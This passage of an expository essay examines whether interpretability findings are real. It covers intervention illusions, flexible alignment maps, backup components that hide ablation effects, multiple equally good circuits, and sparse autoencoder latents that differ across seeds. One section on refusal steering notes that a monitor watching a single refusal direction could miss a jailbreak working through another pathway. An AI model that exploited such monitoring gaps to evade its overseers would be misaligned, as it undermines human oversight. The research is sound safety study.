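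Both sides agree that the diagonal patch changes the output by activating something that is inactive on real inputs. Wu and colleagues consider this a fact about the network that a good method ought to find, while Makelov and colleagues consider it misleading about how the network normally does the task. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later co-wrote the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) kept the word "illusion" and still argued that such pathways ought to be common.

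Entity realism doesn't resolve this disagreement. Neuron 2 can change the output, and researchers could use the diagonal to control the network as reliably as physicists control electrons, so by Hacking's standard something there is real. But Hacking was asking whether electrons exist, and nobody doubts that a network's weights and activations exist. The question here is whether the network uses them in a particular way, and a successful patch shows only that it could use them that way.

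### Activations that no input produces

The illusion depends on creating an activation that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed that many kinds of intervention create such activations, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. They found similar shifts away from natural activations in language models when they patched with the average difference between two classes, replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, or used distributed alignment search.

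The shift is often harmless, because later layers may not respond to it. It can mislead researchers when it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't activate. Grant and colleagues didn't find a general way to tell these cases apart, and they stress that the harm depends on what researchers are claiming. If researchers claim only that a direction can control the output, it doesn't matter whether the network normally works that way.

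In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to test how easily interventions go wrong. The added units are inactive on every test prompt, so they don't affect the models' normal answers, but an intervention can activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the units off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

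In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". In three of the four kinds of planted pathway, later neurons take values outside their normal range. For those three kinds, 81% to 100% of distributed alignment search's successes worked mostly through the planted units. In a task about choosing "is" or "are", the share ranged from 0.2% to 76% and was much lower in GPT-2 than in the larger models. This makes sense because the search looks for any direction that gives the right output, whatever the route.

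On the pronoun task, measuring how far patches moved the activation from natural ones was a poor way to catch bad patches, because those that worked through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine patches were. Looking at what happened downstream worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's decision disappeared.

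They then applied this check to the original models, which had no planted pathways. In every model, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on neurons outside their normal range. The rate was higher only in Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search from using the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successful interventions on "is" and "are" then looked suspicious (49 of 154 in one setting).

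These results support Wu and colleagues' view of how common the problem is, at least for standard interventions on simple tasks. But the fourth kind of planted pathway keeps every neuron within its normal range and makes only the combination of values unusual. The check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes for the other three kinds, but at most 2.6% for this one. If real models contain pathways like this, the check would have missed nearly all of them.

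### Alignment maps without limits

Distributed alignment search normally looks for linear directions, but a network could encode an algorithm's variables in a more complicated way. If researchers allow for this, it becomes easier to conclude wrongly that the network implements the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example of how much a change of variables can do. A device receives four bits and has to determine whether the questions "are bits 1 and 2 equal?" and "are bits 3 and 4 equal?" have the same answer. It stores $d_1$, which is 1 if bits 1 and 2 are equal, and $d_2$, which is the final result. It doesn't store whether bits 3 and 4 are equal, but they are equal exactly when $d_1 = d_2$. We can therefore relabel the pair $(d_1, d_2)$ as $(d_1, b_2)$ without losing information, where $b_2$ is 1 if $d_1 =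 d_2$ and 0 otherwise. In the new variables, the device answers both questions separately and then compares the answers, and every intervention on these variables has the effect it would have in this algorithm.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that *any* algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to *any* network that solves it, provided the alignment map can be as complicated as we like. An alignment map is a reversible relabelling of a network's activations. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer retains enough information to identify the input, that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

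The map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces a different activation, so the map can assign each activation the values the algorithm would have for that input. When researchers change one of those values, the map converts the result into an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues consider their assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that some can fail, such as the assumption that every output can be reached.

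The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, and it guarantees only that a suitable map exists. The experiments showed that flexible maps can be learned, even for networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". A flexible map reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, so the ability to do the task must have come from training the map.

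In another experiment, a small network learned the equality task with vectors in place of bits. Straight directions matched the expected algorithm well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With flexible maps, the difference between layers disappeared, so the weaker match does not by itself show that the third layer no longer kept the two answers in a usable form. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on random versions of this network.

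One response is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training. But this restriction is justified only if the network encodes the variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Linear maps were also sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so they too may have learned some of the task.

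Another response is to require the map to work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction offer the best approach to questions about which maps to allow. They compare the problem to an older one in the philosophy of mind, where a loose enough definition of "implementing a computation" made the notion trivial.

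Generalisation is a good way to exclude lookup tables, but it can't settle every case. The relabelling of the four-bit device is very simple and works for all sixteen inputs, but people could still disagree about whether the device computes $b_2$. For larger networks, researchers should at least run the same search on a random network before treating a high score as evidence about a trained one.

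### Parts that seem to do nothing

An ablation can have no effect even when the network constantly uses the part that researchers removed. Suppose that a network has to output a positive number $x$. Its main component computes $a = x$, a backup computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a)$, and the output is their sum:

$$\text{output} = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - a).$$

Normally the backup is 0 and the main component, $a$, produces the whole output. If researchers set $a$ to zero, the backup rises to $x$ and the output stays the same. Removing only the backup doesn't change the output either. They would have to remove both to see that the network needs at least one of them.

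Something similar happens in large language models. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which components normally inactive on a task became active when researchers ablated another component. A network may also store the same information in two places, as in the toy network that Vigouroux and Sharkey trained to copy a number with either of two attention layers.

The results of Menon and colleagues are therefore less decisive than they seem. Holding the counting latent at a fixed value had no effect. The model still wrote the right number of expressions, so it must have kept count without depending on that latent alone. The latent might be a by-product or one of several copies of the count.

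Testing parts in combination would help, but there are too many combinations to test them all. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues has about 10,000 parts, which form about 50 million pairs. Compensation can also affect checks on other interventions. Liu and Chen warn that when they restrict later neurons to their normal range, other components may compensate, so the check can overstate or understate how much a decision depended on unusual activity.

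### What steering shows about refusal

Language models refuse some harmful requests, and researchers have found directions that make a model refuse more or less often. That effect alone may not justify calling such a direction "the refusal mechanism". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* to separate three kinds of claim.

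If a layer's activations predict whether the model will refuse, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations makes refusals more or less common, then the activations affect refusal under the conditions tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the same change may not work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. When a particular prompt has got past the model, researchers can often find out what change to the activations would have made the model refuse by running the prompt again with that change, but the result may not hold for other prompts.

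Some simple geometry shows why successful steering singles out so little. Suppose that a model refuses whenever $w \cdot x$ is above some threshold, where $x$ is its activation and $w$ is the direction that later layers read. Adding $c$ times a direction $d$ changes this quantity by

$$c\,(w \cdot d).$$

Any $d$ with $w \cdot d > 0$ will therefore produce refusals if $c$ is large enough, and half of all directions meet this condition. But a random direction in a model like Gemma-2-2B is almost perpendicular to $w$, so it would need to be about 50 times as strong as $w$ to have the same effect. A push that large would probably disrupt a real model in other ways. Still, if a direction works only at many times its natural strength, that is weak evidence that the model uses it. According to Grant and colleagues, some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15.

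A direction that works at a natural strength may still be only part of the mechanism. If the model refuses when the sum of two signals is high enough, increasing either one can cause a refusal. Someone who found one signal by steering would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

Researchers also use steering to confirm what a latent means. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that automatic descriptions of latents are based on the text that activates them, so steering is needed to check whether the descriptions also fit what the latents do. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the outcome depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

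This weakens the comparison with Hacking's electrons. Physicists could rely on electrons to lower the ball's charge every time, and could build other instruments on that assumption. A latent whose effect changes with the prompt is a much less dependable tool. The more serious problem for safety is that steering along one direction doesn't reveal what other parts of the network can do. Even if steering along a refusal direction worked every time researchers tried it, a monitor that watches only that direction could miss a jailbreak that works through another part of the network.

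## If several decompositions pass the same tests, which is real?

When researchers find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour and passes their tests, they usually call it *the* circuit for that behaviour. This is justified only if no other circuit would also pass. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria in use. To test whether this holds, they trained networks small enough that they could check the candidates one by one.

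### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. An explanation consists of an algorithm made of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and a mapping that shows which neurons carry out each gate.

One common strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network deleted. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time. They then searched each of these layer by layer for logic gates that fitted each neuron's activations, without counting a swap of 0 and 1 as a new interpretation. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

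The possible readings of one circuit in another XOR network show how such numbers arise. One neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 1, medium when both are 0, and high when exactly one is 1. To read this neuron as a gate, we must choose a line between "off" and "on". If the line is below the medium level, the neuron means "not both", but if it is above, the neuron means "exactly one" and the network has already solved the problem. Other readings differ only in cases that never arise. With the lower line, we can read the neuron as an OR of the two gates that feed it or as a copy of the first, because the second gate is never on when the first is off.

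The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried assigning the intermediate gates of two candidate algorithms to different groups of neurons. They counted a mapping as perfect if its interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%, meaning every swap of values had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm, after excluding those that a broader mapping already covered.

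These totals exaggerate the disagreement. In the other XOR network, one successful formula combines "not both" with "at least one", and another combines "both" with "neither". They use the same neurons and differ only in which value is labelled 1. Similarly, nobody disputes the activations of the neuron with three levels, and the conflict comes from requiring it to be either on or off. But the 85 circuits contain different neurons and connections, so relabelling can't explain their differences.

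As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. The figures for the first strategy are undercounts because the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope for large models that learn many tasks, because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network.

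### Why explanations tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a task as the researcher's choice of questions, admissible explanations and error measure. A task is identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest error, apart from harmless symmetries. The same network can therefore have a single best explanation for one task but not for another. In a typical circuit study, the only question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Interchange interventions add questions about what happens when values inside the network change.

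*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can pass the same tests. The first is underspecification, where the class of allowed explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the results. The unlimited alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues are an extreme case. The remedy is to restrict the class, for example by allowing only simple maps. The second is overdetermination, where the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The remedy is to run more tests, usually by intervening on the network in more ways.

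For example, a very small network could copy its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and output 1 if either node is 1. The circuits to compare are $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both together. Anything outside the circuit being tested is set to 0.

| Test | Network | $A$ alone | $B$ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, $A$ forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
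| $X = 0$, $B$ forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on the first two tests. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle the choice between $A$ and $B$, because they play identical roles. Only the circuit with both nodes is also perfect on the last two tests. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

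### Circuits in language models

Finding two very different circuits that both perform a task is enough to show that a circuit isn't unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two such circuits in GPT-2 for the task about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives the milk. After finding the first circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of more than 32,000, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in at least one of the two circuits. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

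Chen and colleagues also prove that such pairs should exist under mild assumptions. If the output is roughly the sum of what each connection contributes, there are so many subsets of connections that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. A near match is enough because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one.

This proof weakens the conclusion that the model has many mechanisms for the task. A subset of connections can add up to the right answer when researchers run it alone, even if the model never uses that subset as a unit. Several subsets may therefore pass because the test is easy. Another of their experiments, which used a different search method, supports this. They compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match all of the model's next-word predictions. The lowest overlap between runs was 6% for the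 first kind and 34% for the second.

They also argue that there is no common core. Across 20 runs, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. But with those 11 connections alone, the model chooses the right name more than 90% of the time, and with just three of them it does so 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model has almost no effect, while removing any two cuts its accuracy from 100% to about 31%. So there does seem to be an important core, with some backup.

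When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three connections, it found no good circuit for the whole task, but it did find good circuits for each of the two orders of the names separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that this can happen because a model may process different examples of one task by different mechanisms. Two circuits may then describe different examples rather than be rival explanations of the same ones, and a circuit that works on every example may combine several mechanisms.

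The results also depend on the size of the parts chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits in five language models. Circuits made of large components were fairly consistent across examples, but different tasks used largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three language models questions that required two steps, such as getting from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step ("France"). Yavuz also tested every subset of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to cause the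 switch.

This was much more common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly add up, which can explain the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference by 1. If the preference starts at 4, any five neurons reverse it, and the 12 include two separate groups of five. If it starts at 8, reversing it takes nine, and any two groups of nine must overlap. Separate groups may therefore show only that the answer was easy to change, not that the model has two mechanisms.

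### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Two circuits with different connections might still carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with 75 circuits from five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of words. They used one search method with fixed settings for each model and varied only how common the words were. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs on equally common words.

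The differences hardly affected what the circuits could do. Connections found for only one group of words improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on their own group. In every model but the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five sets of circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between common and rare words also worked almost perfectly in these models. A smaller experiment on verb agreement gave similar results.

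Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall. In those six, the connections specific to one did not help with the other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different set of circuits. He returned to GPT-2 small and the task about Mary and John, and varied seven choices a researcher must make, including the search method, how to disable connections and how to measure success. This produced 7,561 results, and a typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. About 48% of the results placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones.

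To test whether the circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. If two circuits agree on a share $p_o$ of the sentences and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The circuits agreed on about 60% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.015.

Part of the explanation is that many of these circuits barely do the task. About a third have just ten connections, and the smallest circuits choose the right name about 51% of the time. Two circuits that choose at random will agree only by chance. By contrast, each circuit that Bayat Makou and colleagues took from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for circuits that were right about 95% of the time, so poor circuits aren't the whole explanation.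 When circuits are that accurate, kappa mostly measures whether they fail on the same few sentences, which is a stricter test than overall accuracy.

The two results are compatible. One method with fixed settings can return circuits that look different but do the same job, while other reasonable settings return circuits that don't do the same job. The results also come from different tasks and models, so nobody yet knows how much of the difference between them is due to the settings.

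### Does it matter if the explanation isn't unique?

Méloux and colleagues point out that a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable for predicting the output of the network with nodes $A$ and $B$, where either node alone gives the right answer. But someone who knew only about $A$ would wrongly expect disabling $A$ to stop the behaviour.

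Asking more questions would expose the second pathway, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that even comparing outputs more strictly can help. But in a large network, researchers don't know where the other pathways are or which inputs activate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem. Interventions may not be enough either, because all 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed them.

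If a tie remains, researchers can report all the equally good explanations and treat what they have in common as the network's structure. Keeping only the parts that appear in every explanation can miss this structure, because what the explanations share is a role that different parts can fill. In the largest model that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, the connections common to all five sets of circuits recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, although those common to most sets recovered nearly all of it. In the small network, circuits $A$ and $B$ have no node in common, yet the network has a definite structure consisting of two copies of the input, either of which is enough.

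### Two versions of mechanics

Physics also has theories that describe the same behaviour in terms of different quantities. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics. Take a mass $m$ on a spring of stiffness $k$, at a distance $q$ from its resting point. The Lagrangian description uses position and velocity $\dot q$, which it combines into

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot q^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \dot q} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}.$$

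Working this out gives $m\ddot q = -kq$, the usual equation for a spring. The Hamiltonian description uses position and momentum $p$:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac{1}{2}kq^2, \qquad \dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q} = -kq.$$

Since $p = m\dot q$, this again gives $m\ddot q = -kq$, so no experiment on the spring could favour one description over the other. It would be odd to conclude that the spring has no real structure, and a realist can say that its real structure is whatever both descriptions agree on.

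Some ties between decompositions are of this kind, such as the two XOR formulas that swap 0 and 1, and the four-bit device described earlier, where we can convert one pair of variables into the other without losing information. In these cases, there may be nothing more to discover about which description is right.

The circuits $A$ and $B$ are different, since no translation turns one into the other and they make different predictions when someone forces $A$ to 1. No one has found a translation between the two circuits that Chen and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, either. To show that two decompositions are versions of the same theory, researchers need both matching outputs and a translation that still works when they intervene on the network.

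## Should real parts reappear when the method is run again?

The easiest way to produce a competing decomposition is to train the same SAE twice with different seeds, the numbers that determine its random starting weights. The seed doesn't affect the network under study or the text it processes. So if the SAE finds a latent with one seed and nothing similar with another, that latent appeared partly by chance.

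Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely check whether features reappear across training runs. A latent that reappears is more likely to reflect the data than the starting weights, and researchers can reuse its label instead of interpreting every new dictionary from scratch. Researchers who want a complete list of a network's features also need runs to agree, because if the list changes with the seed, at most one version can be right.

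### Matching two dictionaries

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers match latents by comparing their directions. If $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are directions of length 1 from the two dictionaries, their cosine similarity is $d_i \cdot d'_j$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers can pair each latent with the closest one in the other dictionary, or use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the two methods give almost the same results.

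Most studies count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close. But 0.7 is a loose standard for showing that two latents mean the same thing. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with each, so a latent for blue squares could count as a match for "blue".

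### How many latents return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder direction (which determines when it is active) and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in another SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of latents were shared in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on a much smaller Pythia model.

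They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model really uses. They also learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. Other researchers had used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, so their matches may partly reflect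 the shared starting weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which latents return. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. A latent's stability was the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a decoder direction close to its own. The average was about 0.75. Some 52% of latents returned in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% returned in at most 5% of them. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 30% for Llama, because the model and dictionary were smaller and the encoder directions didn't have to match.)

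The stable latents carried most of the useful signal. Unstable latents are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one. Removing the stable ones still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones.

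They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score well, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks. So stability can distinguish a trained network from a random one even when the average interpretability score can't. This is probably the best evidence that stability measures something worthwhile.

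It also depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues report these results for the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52% | 10% |
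| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60% | 4% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable and the worst at reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs agreed more between runs than TopK ones. But on a Pythia model, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs agreed more than ordinary ReLU ones, reaching an average similarity of 0.80. They had tuned each type for agreement between runs, and many latents in their ReLU SAE were rarely active and matched poorly. Evidently, the type of SAE doesn't determine its stability on its own.

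Longer training reduces the unstable share only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs also learn to reconstruct activations well long before their latents agree. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens from the same model, Gemma-2-2B. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were already nearly as good, but in one type of SAE only 2% of latents passed the strict test for a match. With 50 million, 29% did. In a weaker match, with a similarity of around 0.5, one latent's description was about medical research and its partner's about mathematical expressions and code.

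### The same plane, different axes

Two people can describe positions in a flat field with different axes. One measures distance east and north, and the other measures distance north-east and north-west. Either pair of axes can locate every point in the field, so both people have found the same plane, even though they share no axis.

An SAE can do the same. Its latents can't have negative strengths, so it needs at least three directions to cover a plane. One run might use three directions at 120 degrees to one another, and another might use their opposites. Both sets cover the same plane, and they do equally well if the activations are spread evenly around it. But the closest directions in the two sets are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no latent counts as having reappeared.

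Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents together occupied a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones. Their effective dimension was about 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also described the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as that run's own. This is much less specific than recovering a plane, because 60% of the dimensions in a model the size of GPT-2 small is still more than 450.

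Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 more confined to a single plane. SAEs found the ordinary features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that features sharing a small subspace can cause instability, though they don't claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

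Curved structures raise a similar problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an SAE can capture a curved concept either with a group of latents that together span the space around it or with latents that each cover a short stretch. If nothing in the data marks where one stretch should end, different runs could divide the same curve in different places.

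A realist can reasonably say that the plane or the curve is the real part in these cases, but then some of the labels people give to individual latents describe arbitrary axes.

Song and colleagues give a condition under which the individual directions are determined. Suppose exactly $k$ latents are active at a time, and no two combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activation. Then, with suitable data, any two dictionaries that meet this condition and rebuild the activations perfectly must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. Three directions in a plane fail the condition if two can be active together, because any two can combine to make the third.

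The amount of data in the theorem is also unrealistic. For a dictionary of $m$ latents, it uses

$$k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

activations. With 16 latents and 3 active at a time, this is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, as in the GPT-2 experiment, it is more than $10^{360}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but only experiments can show that.

### Rare latents and crowded ones

Latents that are active more often tend to reappear more reliably when the method is run again. In the Pythia experiment by Song and colleagues, matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.51 among the rarest latents and 0.96 among the most common. This makes sense because a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and using them to capture common patterns reduces the loss more.

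A real part can therefore fail to return because the network rarely uses it. If a model uses a mechanism on only one token in ten million, for example, leaving it out adds almost nothing to the SAE's loss, so whether any latent represents it may depend on the seed. For someone looking for rare but dangerous behaviour, a latent's failure to return is only weak evidence that it isn't real.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict stability from a single run, so that researchers wouldn't have to train many SAEs. They measured how crowded each latent was, meaning its average cosine similarity with its ten closest neighbours in the same dictionary. They found that crowded latents tended to be more stable. They had expected the reverse, since every run would have to find an isolated latent, while a crowded region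 would leave more freedom to choose directions. Given one stable and one unstable latent, guessing that the more crowded one is stable is right about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing by how often they are active.

The matches between crowded latents seem to be genuine. If many runs put latents in the same region, some direction there could pass the 0.7 threshold without being the same feature, so Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was even higher in the most crowded regions, while the next-closest latent in the other run had almost no correlation. The researchers suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many latents, but they didn't test this directly.

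All of their runs also used the data in the same order, which probably made the latents easier to match. And two latents that are active on the same tokens may still affect the model differently.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

A part that belongs to the network should also reappear when the size of the dictionary changes. Leask and colleagues call a set of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

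A method called stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger SAE and checking whether its reconstructions improve. If a latent makes the reconstructions worse, it probably repeats information that the smaller SAE already has, and it can replace the similar latents there. If a latent improves them, the smaller SAE was missing information.

Leask and colleagues found both new latents and overlapping ones in larger SAEs. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had a new one for the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in an SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. When the new latent was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's. By adding new latents and swapping overlapping ones, Leask and colleagues could turn an SAE with 768 latents into one with 12,288 step by step, and the reconstructions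 improved on average as they did so. This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, though it can't show that any larger one is complete.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the first SAE's 49,152. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts also resembled latents from smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

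This shows that the directions of many latents have meaningful parts, as one would expect if training for sparsity leads an SAE to combine features. It doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Max Planck, who was also a famous German scientist. The parts also depend on the meta-SAE's size, which the researchers chose. Leask and colleagues say that their methods don't identify canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist.

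### Training for agreement

One response to disagreement between runs is to change the training until they agree. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on a small Pythia model. The share of live latents that passed the strict matching test across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents stopped activating. In one setting, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that passed the test rose from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary.

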